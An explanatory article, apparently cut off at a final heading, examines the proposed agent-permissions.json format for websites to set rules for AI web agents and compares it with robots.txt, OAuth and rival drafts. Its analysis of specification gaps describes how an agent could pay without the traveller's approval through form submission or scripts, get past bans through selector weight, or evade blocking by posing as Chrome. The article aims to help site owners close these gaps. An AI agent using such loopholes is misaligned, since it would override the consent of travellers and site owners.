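# Permission manifests for web agents: how websites could declare what AI agents may do

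## What is a permission manifest, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A permission manifest is a machine-readable file in which a website states what AI agents may and may not do on it. Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to find a flight to Lisbon. The airline is glad to let assistants look up flight times and free seats, but it does not want them to confirm or pay for a booking before the traveller has approved it. It has no standard way to publish that rule. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) use a similar travel assistant to argue that site owners must either shut out all automated visitors or build an elaborate login system for them. They propose that sites instead publish a file called agent-permissions.json at a fixed address, listing permitted and forbidden interactions and any conditions. The group behind the proposal, the Lightweight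 Agent Standards Working Group, includes researchers from Oxford, Stanford, Microsoft and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

### How a web agent operates a page

A web agent is software driven by a language model that reads and operates websites to carry out a user's task. Earlier bots were more limited. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes simple scrapers, such as cURL, from automation frameworks, such as Selenium. Simple scrapers download a page's raw code but cannot run its scripts, while automation frameworks control a real browser but follow steps a programmer wrote in advance. Most web agents use this type of framework, with a language model in place of the prewritten steps. The user can therefore give the task in a sentence, and the agent can work on pages its developer never saw.

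The agent works in a loop. The browser first sends the airline's server an HTTP request for a page, normally a GET request, which is the type used to fetch something. The server returns code, which the browser turns into a tree of elements such as headings, links, text fields and buttons. The agent's software then describes the page to the language model. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports that some agents send the model the tree, others send an annotated screenshot, and hybrid agents send both. The model replies with an instruction, such as to click a certain button. The driver, the software through which the agent controls the browser, carries out the instruction. The page changes, and the loop starts again.

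Some clicks only open a menu and send nothing to the server. Others make the browser send another request, which for a booking form is usually a POST request, the type used to submit data.

The manifest format uses CSS selectors to specify which elements of a page a rule applies to. Web designers already use these patterns to pick out elements, for example by class or identifier. If the payment button has the identifier `pay`, the selector `#pay` picks out only that button, while `.seat` picks out every element in the class `seat`. Because the format uses this existing notation, a site can usually write rules without changing its pages.

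Agents can already do much more than read websites. Wang and colleagues tested seven agents, including OpenAI's Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, on a website they built. The agents had to book a flight through a multi-step form, shop, and post in a forum. All seven completed all three tasks, typically within three minutes.

### What robots.txt can express

The nearest thing the web has to the airline's rule is robots.txt, a file for crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and AI companies. Martijn Koster, then at the British software company Nexor, proposed it in February 1994 after robots had swamped servers with rapid requests, and it became a formal standard only in 2022, as Rijo recounts in *Explaining robots.txt* (2026). A site places the file at the top level of its address, and a crawler is supposed to read it before fetching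 anything else. The airline's file might contain three lines:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /booking/
Allow: /booking/seats
```

The first line applies to every crawler that has no separate entry in the file. A site can also name a single crawler, such as GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. Each of the other two lines gives a path, the part of a web address after the domain name. Under *RFC 9309*, the standard written by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, a crawler compares the address it wants with each path, starting from the first character, and obeys the longest match. It may therefore fetch `/booking/seats`, because the Allow line matches more characters than the Disallow line, but it should not fetch the rest of `/booking/`. It may fetch any address that matches neither path.

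Robots.txt rules only cover fetching. The seat page may show a payment button under the seat map, but robots.txt has no way to refer to the button. It also can't distinguish between actions that share an address, and a server can send the seat map in reply to a GET request and accept a booking in reply to a POST request at the same address. The airline could move payment to a separate address and disallow it, but that would forbid assistants to pay at all, when the airline only wanted the traveller to approve first.

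The robots.txt standard also has no way to limit how often a crawler makes requests. Some sites add a crawl-delay line to ask crawlers to pause between requests, but it never became part of the standard, Rijo notes, and Google ignores it.

### What sites do instead

Site owners have reason to want some control. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that automated visits make up more than half of the traffic to the sites the company serves, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. Cloudflare filters and speeds up traffic between websites and their visitors, and 22.7% of all websites used it in May 2026, according to a count that Fayolle and colleagues cite.

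The usual tool is a web application firewall, which inspects each request before passing it to the site. The simplest firewall rules match a visitor's declared name or network address and respond with HTTP status code 403, "Forbidden". Because anyone can fake a name, commercial bot detectors use other evidence as well. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes how Cloudflare combines known software fingerprints, JavaScript checks and machine-learning models into a bot score, an estimate of how likely a request is to be automated. This score helps separate machines from people, but it doesn't help an airline that is happy for machines to check its timetable and objects only when they buy up seats.

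As a result, sites often refuse everything that looks like an agent. In October 2026, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) compared how 4,705 popular sites treated two visitors that differed only in the name they declared. One used Chrome's name, and the other used ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's software uses when it fetches a page for a person. About 21% of the sites served the visitor calling itself Chrome but refused the one calling itself ChatGPT-User. Of the refusals of such on-demand fetchers, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt file did not forbid them.

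Some of this blocking is defence against impostors. The researchers were only borrowing the agents' names, and when Anthropic's real fetcher requested 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it, it received 77% of them. Less visited sites also refused on-demand fetchers less often, roughly 8 to 11% of the time. But developers without a large company's recognised network addresses have a perverse incentive to disguise their agents as ordinary browsers, because 61% of the refusals given to an AI name disappeared when the same program identified itself as Chrome.

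Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced separate settings for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents, with the last category covering automated activity in real time on a person's behalf. According to Cloudflare (2026), domains added since 15 September 2026 block agents and training crawlers by default on pages that display ads. These settings control only whether an agent can access a page, not what it may do there.

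Sites also use CAPTCHAs, tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as copying distorted letters or picking out photographs of pedestrian crossings. Much of the burden falls on people. Sajka, White and Cooper (2021), in *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*, cite a Cloudflare estimate that each test takes 32 seconds, and explain that a screen reader cannot process the distorted image for a blind user. *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025), from Luxembourg's accessibilite.public.lu, reports a check of 821 public websites that found CAPTCHAs on 101. Of those 101 sites, 53 used an object-recognition version with known accessibility problems. Some blind people now use a language model to solve such tests, with a high success rate.

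These defences also don't reliably keep agents out. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on basic CAPTCHA tasks, and the best model solved 90% of them. Agents did worse under more realistic conditions, but developers have since released stronger models. Fayolle and colleagues ran six web agents on test sites protected by a range of defences and found that some agents got past every defence.

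The opposite course is to admit programs by a separate route, such as an API, an interface through which software sends structured requests instead of clicking on pages. The site can issue a developer an API key, a secret string that the developer's program attaches to each request. With OAuth 2.0, a user can let a program act on an account without giving it the password. The program instead receives a token, which the site can limit to certain kinds of action, called scopes. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to apply OAuth and related standards to AI agents.

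OAuth would give the airline most of what it wants. The airline could issue tokens that allow seat lookups but not payments, and its server would reject any payment request made with such a token. But a site that uses OAuth has to run an authorization server and manage credentials and tokens, and one that uses API keys has to issue, restrict, monitor and replace them. Marro and colleagues consider this work disproportionate for most websites, especially small ones and personal blogs. Agent developers also have to integrate with each site separately, and many scrape the pages instead. An existing interface may also be too coarse. Imbue, an AI company, points to services that offer no scopes, or none narrow enough for a user's task.

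### Separating compliant agents from rule-breaking ones

Cardillo (2026) makes the same complaint in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Cardillo writes that bot detectors, CAPTCHAs and rate limits routinely stop agents because no approved channel exists for them.

Marro and colleagues propose that sites distinguish between compliant and noncompliant agents instead of sorting visitors by whether they are automated. Compliant agents are built to read a site's manifest and follow it. Others break the rules, either because they are malicious or because they weren't built to check for a manifest. A site with a manifest could admit compliant agents and focus on blocking the others. The airline would keep the business that compliant assistants bring, and its firewall would have fewer visitors to guard against.

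This rests on a guess that developers will cooperate. Marro and colleagues only "suspect" that many agents would comply if given the opportunity, citing as precedent the large search engines, which have mostly followed robots.txt. They concede that scrapers often ignore it because their operators want as much data as possible, whatever the site prefers. A manifest can coordinate parties whose interests already roughly align, but it does little where they conflict. Marro and colleagues therefore do not expect much interest from sites that depend on advertising, since even an agent that follows the rules doesn't view ads as a person would.

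A site also has to recognise a compliant agent before it can admit one. Anthropic's genuine fetcher succeeded in tests by Chen and colleagues, which suggests that many sites already let in automated visitors whose identity they can confirm. But an airline that can confirm a request came from Anthropic's software still doesn't know which buttons the agent will press.

A manifest settles one of several issues between a site and its automated visitors. The table uses Marro and colleagues' classification, with the airline as the example.

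| Matter | Example | What it settles for the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to crawl | robots.txt | Which addresses a crawler may fetch |
| Permission to use content | AIPref, an IETF project on preferences about data use | Whether an AI company may train a model on the airline's travel guides |
| Permission to interact | agent-permissions.json | Whether an agent may press the payment button, and on what condition |
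| Structured access | MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way for AI applications to call a server's tools | How an agent can look up seats without operating the page |
| Payment | Pay per Crawl, Cloudflare's charge for page requests | What a crawler owes for a page |
| Blocking | Web application firewall | Which visitors receive a 403 in place of the page |

A site can combine these. It might charge crawlers for bulk access to its pages and also use a manifest to govern clicks, since paying for a page doesn't in itself give a crawler the right to submit the form on it. Charging is still uncommon. Chen and colleagues recorded refusals of AI visitors, and 3.9% of them were requests for payment.

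### Declaring a rule and enforcing it

Publishing a rule does not enforce it. Koster and colleagues state in the robots.txt standard that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", and they advise sites that need to control access to use a real security measure, such as HTTP authentication. They also warn that listing a private path in robots.txt reveals it to everyone who opens the file.

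The Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group's specification, *agent-permissions.json*, likewise describes the file as "advisory and non-binding". However, agents that claim to honour the format must not exceed the permissions granted. Marro and colleagues deliberately left out enforcement because many small sites could not run an enforcement system, and because a format confined to permissions stays simple and stable while detection and blocking methods change.

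The airline's manifest might allow an agent to click the payment button only if a human confirms it. A compliant agent's driver checks that entry before clicking, and the agent stops to ask the traveller. The airline's server can receive an identical POST request from an agent that clicks without checking, in which case the airline can't tell from the request whether anyone agreed. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the general difficulty that servers interact only with the agent, not the person it acts for. An airline that must be certain of the traveller's consent has to obtain it directly, for instance by sending a code to the traveller's phone before taking payment.

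## What can agent-permissions.json allow, forbid or limit?

An airline that adopts agent-permissions.json writes its rules in JSON, a common text format. Each rule about the page combines a type of action, such as clicking, with a CSS selector that identifies the elements the rule covers. The airline can attach conditions to a rule, such as an hourly limit or the traveller's approval. It writes rules about broader behaviour, such as hoarding seats, as ordinary sentences in the same file. Marro and colleagues chose JSON over a special notation like that of robots.txt because existing software can already read it.

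The paper explains the design of agent-permissions.json, and the detailed specification is in the Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group's GitHub repository. The repository contains the list of actions, a sample file and a schema that software can use to check whether a file is valid. In March 2026 the group still described the standard as a work in progress, and the repository and the paper differ on some points.

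### Where agents find the file

An agent looks for the manifest at a fixed path on the airline's domain, `/.well-known/agent-permissions.json`. The airline can also add a link tag to the code of a page, pointing to a different file:

```html
<link rel="agent-permissions" href="https://air.example/booking-rules.json">
```

On a page with this tag, the linked file overrides the one at the fixed path. The airline needs the tag to set different rules for different pages, because a rule has no field for a path. A rule about `#pay` in the main file applies to any element with that ID on every page the file covers.

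Neither the paper nor the repository describes a way to merge the two files. The linked file seems to replace the main one, so the airline would have to copy any site-wide ban into it. An agent must also fetch a page before it can see the tag, so it can't know the page's rules in advance.

The Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group expects agents to keep a copy of the manifest for as long as the server's caching instructions allow. An agent then doesn't have to request the manifest before every click, but it may keep using an old copy for a while after the airline changes a rule.

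### A manifest for the airline

Suppose the airline wants agents to search freely and to try to book no more than 10 times an hour. They must ask the traveller before paying, and they may not cancel a booking. The airline could publish this file:

```json
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "author": "Example Air"
  },
  "strict": false,
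  "resource_rules": [
    {
      "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#book",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": {
        "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 }
      }
    },
    {
      "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#pay",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
    },
    {
      "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": ".cancel",
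      "allowed": false
    }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    {
      "directive": "MUST",
      "description": "Show the traveller the full price before asking for approval to pay."
    },
    {
      "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Hold seats on several flights for the same traveller.",
      "exceptions": "MAY hold two flights while the traveller chooses between them."
    }
  ],
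  "api": [
    {
      "type": "openapi",
      "endpoint": "https://air.example/timetable.yaml",
      "description": "Flight times and free seats"
    }
  ]
}
```

The `metadata` field gives the version of the format and the time of the last update. Naming an author is optional under the schema.

The `strict` field controls what happens when no rule covers an action. The airline has set it to `false`, so an agent may do anything the file doesn't forbid, and searching needs no rule. With `true`, the airline would have to explicitly permit reading, typing and scrolling before an agent could search. The file would be longer, but a new button would stay off limits until the airline added a rule allowing it.

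### Resource rules

Each resource rule has a verb, a selector and an `allowed` value of `true` or `false`. The verb names the type of action. The repository defines 15 specific verbs, plus `all`, which stands for any of them.

| Group | Verbs | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | `read_content`, `read_metadata` | Visible text, or background data such as the page title |
| Moving around | `follow_link`, `scroll_page` | Opening a link, or scrolling the page or a part of it |
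| Controls and forms | `click_element`, `set_input_value`, `submit_form` | Clicking, filling in fields or choosing options, and sending a form |
| Scripts | `execute_script` | Running code inside the page |
| Media | `play_media`, `pause_media`, `mute_media`, `unmute_media` | Controlling audio and video |
| Files and copying | `upload_file`, `download_file`, `copy_to_clipboard` | Sending or saving files, and copying content |

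A larger task consists of several of these actions. To fill in a passenger form, for example, an agent would use `set_input_value` once for each field and then `submit_form`.

The rules apply to all agents alike because the manifest schema, unlike robots.txt, has no field for naming an agent. The airline therefore can't give an assistant it trusts more freedom than an unknown one. Marro and colleagues mention that rules for different classes of user could be added later.

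A rule can also carry up to four modifiers, which set conditions on an action.

**`rate_limit`** caps the number of actions in a period. The airline allows 10 clicks on the booking button in 3,600 seconds. The limit applies to each running copy of an agent (an "agent instance"), so two copies could click 20 times between them. Although the maximum is called `max_requests`, it counts actions, not requests to the server. The schema doesn't specify whether the hour is fixed or rolling. If it is fixed, an agent could click 10 times at 9:59 and 10 more at 10:00. The schema also accepts a maximum without a period, which makes the limit's meaning unclear.

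**`burst`** limits how many actions an agent instance may have in progress at once. The repository's sample file sets it to 5 for a button with the ID `buy`.

**`time_window`** restricts an action to certain hours, such as `08:00-20:00 UTC`. It takes only one range and can't distinguish weekdays from weekends. Since Lisbon is an hour ahead of UTC in summer, an airline there would have to edit the file twice a year to keep the same local hours.

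**`human_in_the_loop`** requires a person to confirm the action explicitly. The format doesn't specify what the agent must show that person, or whether one approval can cover several clicks. For example, a traveller might approve a payment before the airline adds a baggage fee. The modifier also can't depend on the amount, so the airline can't use it to require approval only for fares above €200.

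### Action guidelines and API references

Some behaviour isn't tied to a particular element. An agent that clicks the booking button five times might be hoarding seats or booking for five members of a family. The airline can address this with an action guideline, a sentence for the language model to interpret. The driver checks resource rules in code, but developers typically put action guidelines in the model's instructions.

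Each guideline begins with MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD or SHOULD NOT, which have fixed meanings in internet standards. MUST states an absolute requirement, while SHOULD lets an agent do otherwise for a good reason. An optional `exceptions` field holds a second sentence that states an exception, such as the airline's permission to hold two flights while the traveller chooses.

The Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group wants agent software to record violations. Breaking a MUST NOT counts as an error, breaking a SHOULD NOT as a warning, and ignoring a SHOULD as a note. The specification omits MUST from this list, so it's unclear which level applies when an agent fails to show the full price. The format also has no way to send these records to the airline.

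The `api` field lists interfaces an agent can use instead of the page. Each entry gives a type, an address and a description, and can link to documentation. The type is `openapi`, a common way of describing web APIs, or one of two agent protocols, `mcp` and `a2a`. Marro and colleagues think using an API is almost always better than operating the page, but an agent may still use the page if the API doesn't offer what it needs.

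### From an attempted action to a decision

Before an agent acts, its driver looks for rules that match both the verb and the element. If any of them names the specific verb, the driver ignores rules for `all`. If several rules still match, the driver applies the one with the most specific selector, as in CSS. If none match, `strict` determines whether the action is allowed. When the chosen rule allows the action, the driver checks the modifiers.

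Here is how several actions on the airline's site would turn out:

| Attempted action | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type "Lisbon" into the search box | No rule matches, and `strict` is `false` | Allow |
| Click `#book` for the third time in an hour | The `#book` rule, within its limit | Allow |
| Click `#book` for the eleventh time in an hour | The `#book` rule, over its limit | Deny for now |
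| Click `#pay` | The `#pay` rule, with `human_in_the_loop` | Ask the traveller |
| Click a button in the class `cancel` | The `.cancel` rule | Deny |
| Use `submit_form` on the payment form | No rule matches, and `strict` is `false` | Allow without asking |

The airline's manifest has a mistake in its rules for the payment form. It requires approval before an agent clicks the payment button, but it has no rule for submitting the form directly, which is a different verb. An agent could therefore pay without asking the traveller and still follow every resource rule.

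### One act, several verbs

Links have the same problem. The repository defines `follow_link` as activating a link and `click_element` as clicking an element, including a link. Browser drivers generally have one command for clicking, so the agent's developer has to decide which verb applies.

How an agent classifies an action can change what it is allowed to do. One example rule from Marro and colleagues requires human confirmation for `follow_link` on every element. Another forbids `click_element` on anything in the class `no-agent`. If a link belongs to that class, an agent that classifies opening it as a click is forbidden to do so, while an agent that classifies it as following a link may open it once a person agrees. On a link outside that class, only the second agent needs confirmation. In either case, both agents could reasonably claim to comply.

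Agent developers could avoid this by checking every verb that fits an action and obeying the strictest result, but the specification doesn't include this rule. Until it does, site owners have to anticipate each way an agent could perform an action.

Repeating a rule for each verb doesn't work well for rate limits. If the airline allowed 10 clicks on `#book` and 10 uses of `submit_form` on the booking form, an agent might make 20 attempts an hour. The airline would do better to forbid direct submission and leave the button as the only route. If the booking and payment forms both have the class `purchase`, one more rule is enough:

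```json
{
  "verb": "submit_form",
  "selector": ".purchase, .purchase *",
  "allowed": false
}
```

The selector covers the forms and everything inside them, because an agent can submit a form through a button or field within it. The drawback is that a cautious driver might also treat a click on the payment button as submitting the form, and refuse it. The traveller would then have to press the button themselves, which the airline would probably prefer to an unapproved payment.

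An agent could also get around the rules by running a script that presses a button or submits a form. If `strict` is set to `false`, the airline would need to forbid `execute_script` as well.

None of the verbs clearly covers opening an address directly. If the airline's cancellation page has its own address, an agent could open it without clicking or following a link. Setting `strict` to `true` might not help, because it's unclear whether opening an address counts as an action in this format. The airline could still forbid agents from clicking the cancel button on that page.

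### When rules conflict

A site often needs a general rule and an exception to it, so the format has to define which one takes precedence. The Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group specifies that a rule for a specific verb overrides a rule for `all`, and that CSS priority applies between rules with the same verb.

In CSS, each selector has a weight, which browsers use to choose between conflicting styles. MDN's *Specificity*, a guide for web developers, describes the weight as three counts: the number of identifiers in the selector, the number of classes and similar conditions, and the number of element types, such as `button`. Browsers compare identifiers first, then classes, then types, so one identifier outranks any number of classes. The selector `*`, which matches everything, has no weight. If two selectors weigh the same, browsers use the later one.

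This produces a surprising result with the example rules in the paper. Marro and colleagues forbid clicks on `.no-agent`, and they allow up to 10 clicks an hour on `#post`. Consider a button that matches both selectors:

```html
<button id="post" class="no-agent">Post</button>
```

Both rules use `click_element`, so the verb doesn't settle the conflict. The selector `.no-agent` has one class and no IDs, so its weight is 0-1-0. The selector `#post` has a weight of 1-0-0, so it takes precedence, and an agent may press the button 10 times an hour. Adding the `no-agent` class to the button to keep agents away would therefore have no effect.

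Other permission systems check rules that deny an action before rules that allow it. Docker's *Permissions* describes one such system, which controls the tools that software may call. Under that order, the `no-agent` class would always work as a ban, but a site couldn't forbid clicks on everything in a menu and then make an exception for one button. CSS priority allows such exceptions, and web designers already know how it works. But a mistake in a manifest could let an agent publish a post, which is more serious than the visual flaws that styling mistakes usually cause.

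The site owner can fix the example by giving the ban more weight with the selector `.no-agent:not(#x)`. It matches elements in the class that don't have the identifier `x`, and MDN explains that an identifier inside `:not()` still counts towards the weight. The selector therefore weighs 1-1-0 and outweighs `#post`. Repeating the class, as in `.no-agent.no-agent`, isn't enough, because two classes weigh less than one identifier. MDN advises developers to explain such tricks in a comment, but JSON has no comments, and the manifest schema would reject an extra field for one.

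Because specific verbs take priority over `all`, a manifest can also permit an action that the site owner meant to forbid. Suppose the airline forbids `all` on `#pay` but allows `click_element` on `*` in another rule. An agent may click the payment button, because the driver compares verbs before it considers the ban's narrower selector.

It is less clear whether the modifiers on a losing rule still apply. Suppose the airline allows all clicks between 08:00 and 20:00 and also allows clicks on `#pay` with human confirmation. The `#pay` rule wins, but the specification leaves open whether the time limit still applies to payments. It would under the CSS approach, in which browsers resolve each property separately, so a heading can take its colour from one rule and its size from another. If the driver instead applies only the winning rule, an agent could pay at midnight with the traveller's approval.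 The airline can avoid this ambiguity by repeating the time limit in the `#pay` rule.

### Selectors that miss their target

A selector picks out the elements that match it, but not the elements inside them. The repository's sample file forbids `follow_link` on `.private-area`. Web designers would normally give that class to a whole section of a page, not to each link in it, so the rule wouldn't cover the links. Since the sample file also sets `strict` to `false`, an agent could follow every link in the private area. The selector `.private-area a` would fix this by matching the links inside the section.

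Buttons can have the same problem. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (Kluge and Stocco, 2025) describes how a button may consist of a button tag, an icon and some text, any of which triggers it when clicked. An agent that works from a screenshot might click the icon on the payment button, but the selector `#pay` matches only the button. The Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group's *Agent Permissions Python Library* checks one verb against one element at a time, so the outcome may depend on which element the agent passes to it. The airline can cover the button and everything inside it with `#pay, #pay *`.

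Selectors also can't reach anything inside an embedded frame, which is a separate page displayed within another. Many shops use one to show a payment company's card form. The specification doesn't settle whose manifest governs a button inside such a frame.

Even a correct selector can stop working after a redesign. Automated tests have the same problem, because they use CSS selectors and similar patterns, called locators, to find the elements they check. In *ReproBreak*, Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues (2026) searched 359 open-source projects and found 9,572 locator changes in 211 of them. Developers sometimes update a locator that still works, so the researchers rebuilt four projects and put the old locators back into the updated tests. Of the 580 changes they could check this way, 449 (77%) were real breaks. The four projects were among the ten with the most locator changes, so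 other sites may have fewer breaks.

When a locator breaks in a test, the test usually fails and a developer finds out, but nothing warns the developer when a selector in a manifest stops matching. Suppose a designer renames the class `cancel` to `cancel-trip`. The airline's ban no longer matches anything, and because `strict` is `false`, agents may now cancel bookings. If `strict` were `true`, a similar change could stop agents from using the search button, which would be a nuisance but much safer.

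A selector can also start to match the wrong element. Kluge and Stocco compared two versions of Zoom's home page. In September 2022, a selector that relied on an element's position in a list matched a button for calling a telephone number. In January 2023, the same selector matched the "Support" button. In the same way, a permission written for a harmless button could come to apply to a risky one.

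Sites can reduce the risk by selecting elements by identifier and class instead of position. They could also check in their own tests that each selector in the manifest still finds the right element. Kluge and Stocco's method compares elements on the old and new versions of a page, using features such as their text, shape and surroundings. In realistic tests, it found 98.8% of the elements whose locators had broken. An airline could use a tool like this to suggest updates to its manifest, but its staff would still need to check the payment and cancel buttons by hand.

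### Disagreements between the paper and the schema

A manifest with only the fields that the paper requires fails validation against the schema in the repository. Marro and colleagues list four top-level fields and make `metadata` and `resource_rules` mandatory. The schema has a fifth field, `strict`, which the paper doesn't mention. The schema requires `strict` and `metadata` but makes `resource_rules` optional. For now, the safest course is to include `metadata`, `resource_rules` and `strict`, as the airline's manifest does.

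The Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group recommends that an agent treat an invalid file as absent. The agent must not take any extra permission from the file and has to fall back on its own safety policies. One missing field could therefore invalidate the file and remove every prohibition in it. If the agent's policies let it press buttons on sites that have no manifest, it may press the airline's cancel button too.

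The two documents also conflict over future additions. Marro and colleagues want the format to grow without breaking older agents, which may ignore optional fields they don't recognise. But the schema sets `additionalProperties` to `false` throughout. According to the JSON Schema documentation page *object*, this setting makes an object invalid if it contains a field the schema doesn't list. An older agent that checks a manifest against its own copy of the schema would therefore reject the whole manifest because of one new field.

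The written specification also contradicts the schema on new verbs. It requires agents to treat an unknown verb as forbidden, but the schema accepts only the verbs on its current list, so an agent would discard a file containing a new verb before it could apply that rule.

Letting agents ignore new fields could be dangerous. Suppose a later version adds a `max_price` modifier, and the airline uses it to limit automated purchases to €200. An older agent that ignored the modifier would take the rule as permission to buy at any price. Agents could safely ignore a new field that only describes the file, such as a contact address, but they should refuse an action when the rule that allows it contains a condition they don't understand. The manifest includes its version, but neither document specifies how an older agent should handle a newer version.

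### Generating a manifest automatically

Few owners of small sites will want to work out selector weights, so Marro and colleagues built a tool that generates the manifest. The owner describes the policy in ordinary language, for example "don't let agents register an account". The tool then crawls the site, looks for the relevant elements and produces a file with resource rules and action guidelines.

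The generator saves the owner from inspecting each page, but it covers only the pages it reaches. A simple crawl might miss a payment page, for example, if the page appears only after a visitor has chosen a flight and entered passenger details.

Another of the paper's sample policies forbids agents from clicking links with "buy" in the text. Standard CSS selectors can't select elements by their text, so the tool must find those links and identify them by some other feature, such as a class. If the airline later adds a "Buy extra baggage" link without that feature, the manifest won't cover it until someone runs the tool again. Marro and colleagues suggest building the tool into the software that publishes a site, so that each update produces a new manifest. The owner would still have to check that the tool had translated the policy correctly.

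The paper presents the generator and the Python library as evidence that the format is feasible, but it reports no measured trial of either. It gives no figures for how often the generator picks the right elements or how many mistakes site owners make when they write the rules themselves.

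## How do other proposed formats state the same rules?

The airline could also write its policy in at least six other formats, most of them published in 2026. agent-permissions.json attaches most of its rules to page elements, but the other formats attach theirs to business actions, web addresses, API endpoints or types of visitor. This affects which parts of the policy a format can express and how an agent recognises that a rule applies.

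None of these formats is a standard, and neither is agent-permissions.json. Three are individual Internet-Drafts, documents that one person submits to the IETF for discussion. The IETF has approved none of them, and each expires after about six months unless its author publishes a new version. A fourth comes from a Community Group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards such as CSS. People can join the group without being W3C members, and W3C's *Agent-to-Web Framework (A2WF) Community Group* (2026) notes that hosting the group "does not imply endorsement" of its activities.

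### Naming the action instead of the button

The Agent-to-Web Framework (A2WF) has a policy file, siteai.json, with entries such as `search`, `checkout` and `cancelOrder`. Each entry names what an agent is trying to do, regardless of which button it uses. Wolfgang Wimmer, who manages a software consultancy in Bratislava, proposed the A2WF group in March 2026. The group had twelve participants from five organisations when Wimmer (2026) announced the first draft on 30 April and called it a working document.

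In its specification, the A2WF Community Group (2026) sorts permissions into three groups. The `read` group covers information such as prices, `action` covers what agents do, and `data` covers sensitive records such as past orders. Each entry has an `allowed` value, and it can also have a rate limit, a requirement for human confirmation and an explanatory note. The airline's policy would look roughly like this:

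```json
{
  "@context": "https://schema.org",
  "specVersion": "1.0",
  "identity": {
    "domain": "https://air.example",
    "name": "Example Air",
    "inLanguage": "en"
  },
  "defaults": { "agentAccess": "open" },
  "permissions": {
    "read": {
      "availability": { "allowed": true },
      "pricing": { "allowed": true }
    },
    "action": {
      "search": { "allowed": true },
      "bookAppointment": { "allowed": true, "rateLimit": 1 },
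      "checkout": {
        "allowed": true,
        "humanVerification": true,
        "note": "Travellers should see the full price before they approve."
      },
      "cancelOrder": { "allowed": false }
    },
    "data": {}
  },
  "humanVerification": {
    "methods": ["redirect-to-browser"],
    "requiredFor": ["checkout"]
  },
  "discovery": { "openApi": "https://air.example/timetable.yaml" }
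}
```

The specification lists nine actions. Booking a seat fits `bookAppointment`, which also covers reservations. Some of the airline's rules don't survive the move:

| The airline's rule | Closest match in siteai.json | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search freely | `search`, with open access as the default | Kept |
| Try to book at most 10 times an hour | `rateLimit` of 1 on `bookAppointment` | Up to 60 attempts an hour |
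| Ask the traveller before paying | `humanVerification` on `checkout` | Kept |
| Never cancel a booking | `cancelOrder` set to `false` | Kept |
| Show the full price before asking for approval | A note | No binding force |
| Don't hold seats on several flights | None | Lost |
| Use the timetable API | `openApi` | Kept |

`rateLimit` can't express the airline's hourly limit on booking attempts because it is a whole number of requests per minute. The lowest setting that still permits booking is one request a minute, which allows six times the hourly total the airline wants. That setting can also be too strict, since an agent that loses a seat to another customer would have to wait before trying again. The format has an hourly limit, `maxRequestsPerHour`, but it covers the whole site. If the airline set it to 10, an agent could use up its allowance just by looking at flights. The airline would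 have to count booking attempts on its own server.

But the payment rule is stronger. The `checkout` entry covers the purchase however the agent completes it, so the agent can no longer avoid approval by submitting the form directly, and the rule still works if a designer renames the button. The airline can also choose how the traveller confirms, either with a code sent by email or text message or with `redirect-to-browser`, which presumably hands the payment page to the traveller.

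The drawback is that the agent has to work out which action it is about to perform. A driver can check in code whether a button matches `#pay`, but it can't tell from siteai.json whether a button labelled "Continue" counts as `bookAppointment`, `checkout` or neither, so the language model has to judge. Moving a flight to another day is even harder to classify, since it could count as a cancellation, a new booking or both. The airline could add a `changeFlight` entry, but agents must ignore entries they don't recognise.

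A website could connect actions with buttons by publishing a list of which button performs which action. Han (2026) proposes a manifest that uses CSS selectors to show agents how to carry out a transaction. In a test on one multi-step transaction, it raised the success rate from 20% to 100% and cut the text the agent had to process by 81.9%. Han's manifest gives directions rather than permissions, but a driver could use a similar list to identify which button counts as `checkout`. The website would then have to update the selectors after each redesign, as it does with agent-permissions.json.

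### Grading actions by risk

A site can grade its actions by risk instead of deciding separately whether each one needs approval. *IntentWeb AgentManifest* (Jernalczyk, 2026), an experimental individual Internet-Draft, defines four risk grades for what it calls capabilities. The draft is dated 6 July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027.

Low-risk capabilities are public and read-only, such as looking up flights. Medium-risk ones submit data or start a process, such as filling in passenger details. High-risk ones change the state of a user's account or the business, such as moving a passenger to another seat. Critical ones include payments, orders, legal commitments and anything destructive or irreversible, so paying for a flight and cancelling it would both be critical.

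Jernalczyk's rules require explicit confirmation and an audit record for every high-risk or critical action. The airline can't waive approval for payments, whereas in agent-permissions.json it could do so by leaving out one modifier. Consent also covers only one use of a capability, so a traveller who approves one payment has not approved the next. The agent-permissions.json format doesn't specify whether one approval covers later payments.

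The grades depend on honest labelling. A shop that wanted quicker sales could mark its payment step as medium risk, and an agent would have to notice the wrong label to protect the user. The grades are also coarse, because a €20 baggage fee and a €2,000 fare are both graded as critical.

The draft doesn't describe how to forbid a capability or set an hourly limit. The airline would probably leave cancellation out of its list, but an agent might not treat the omission as a ban.

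### Listing endpoints or types of visitor

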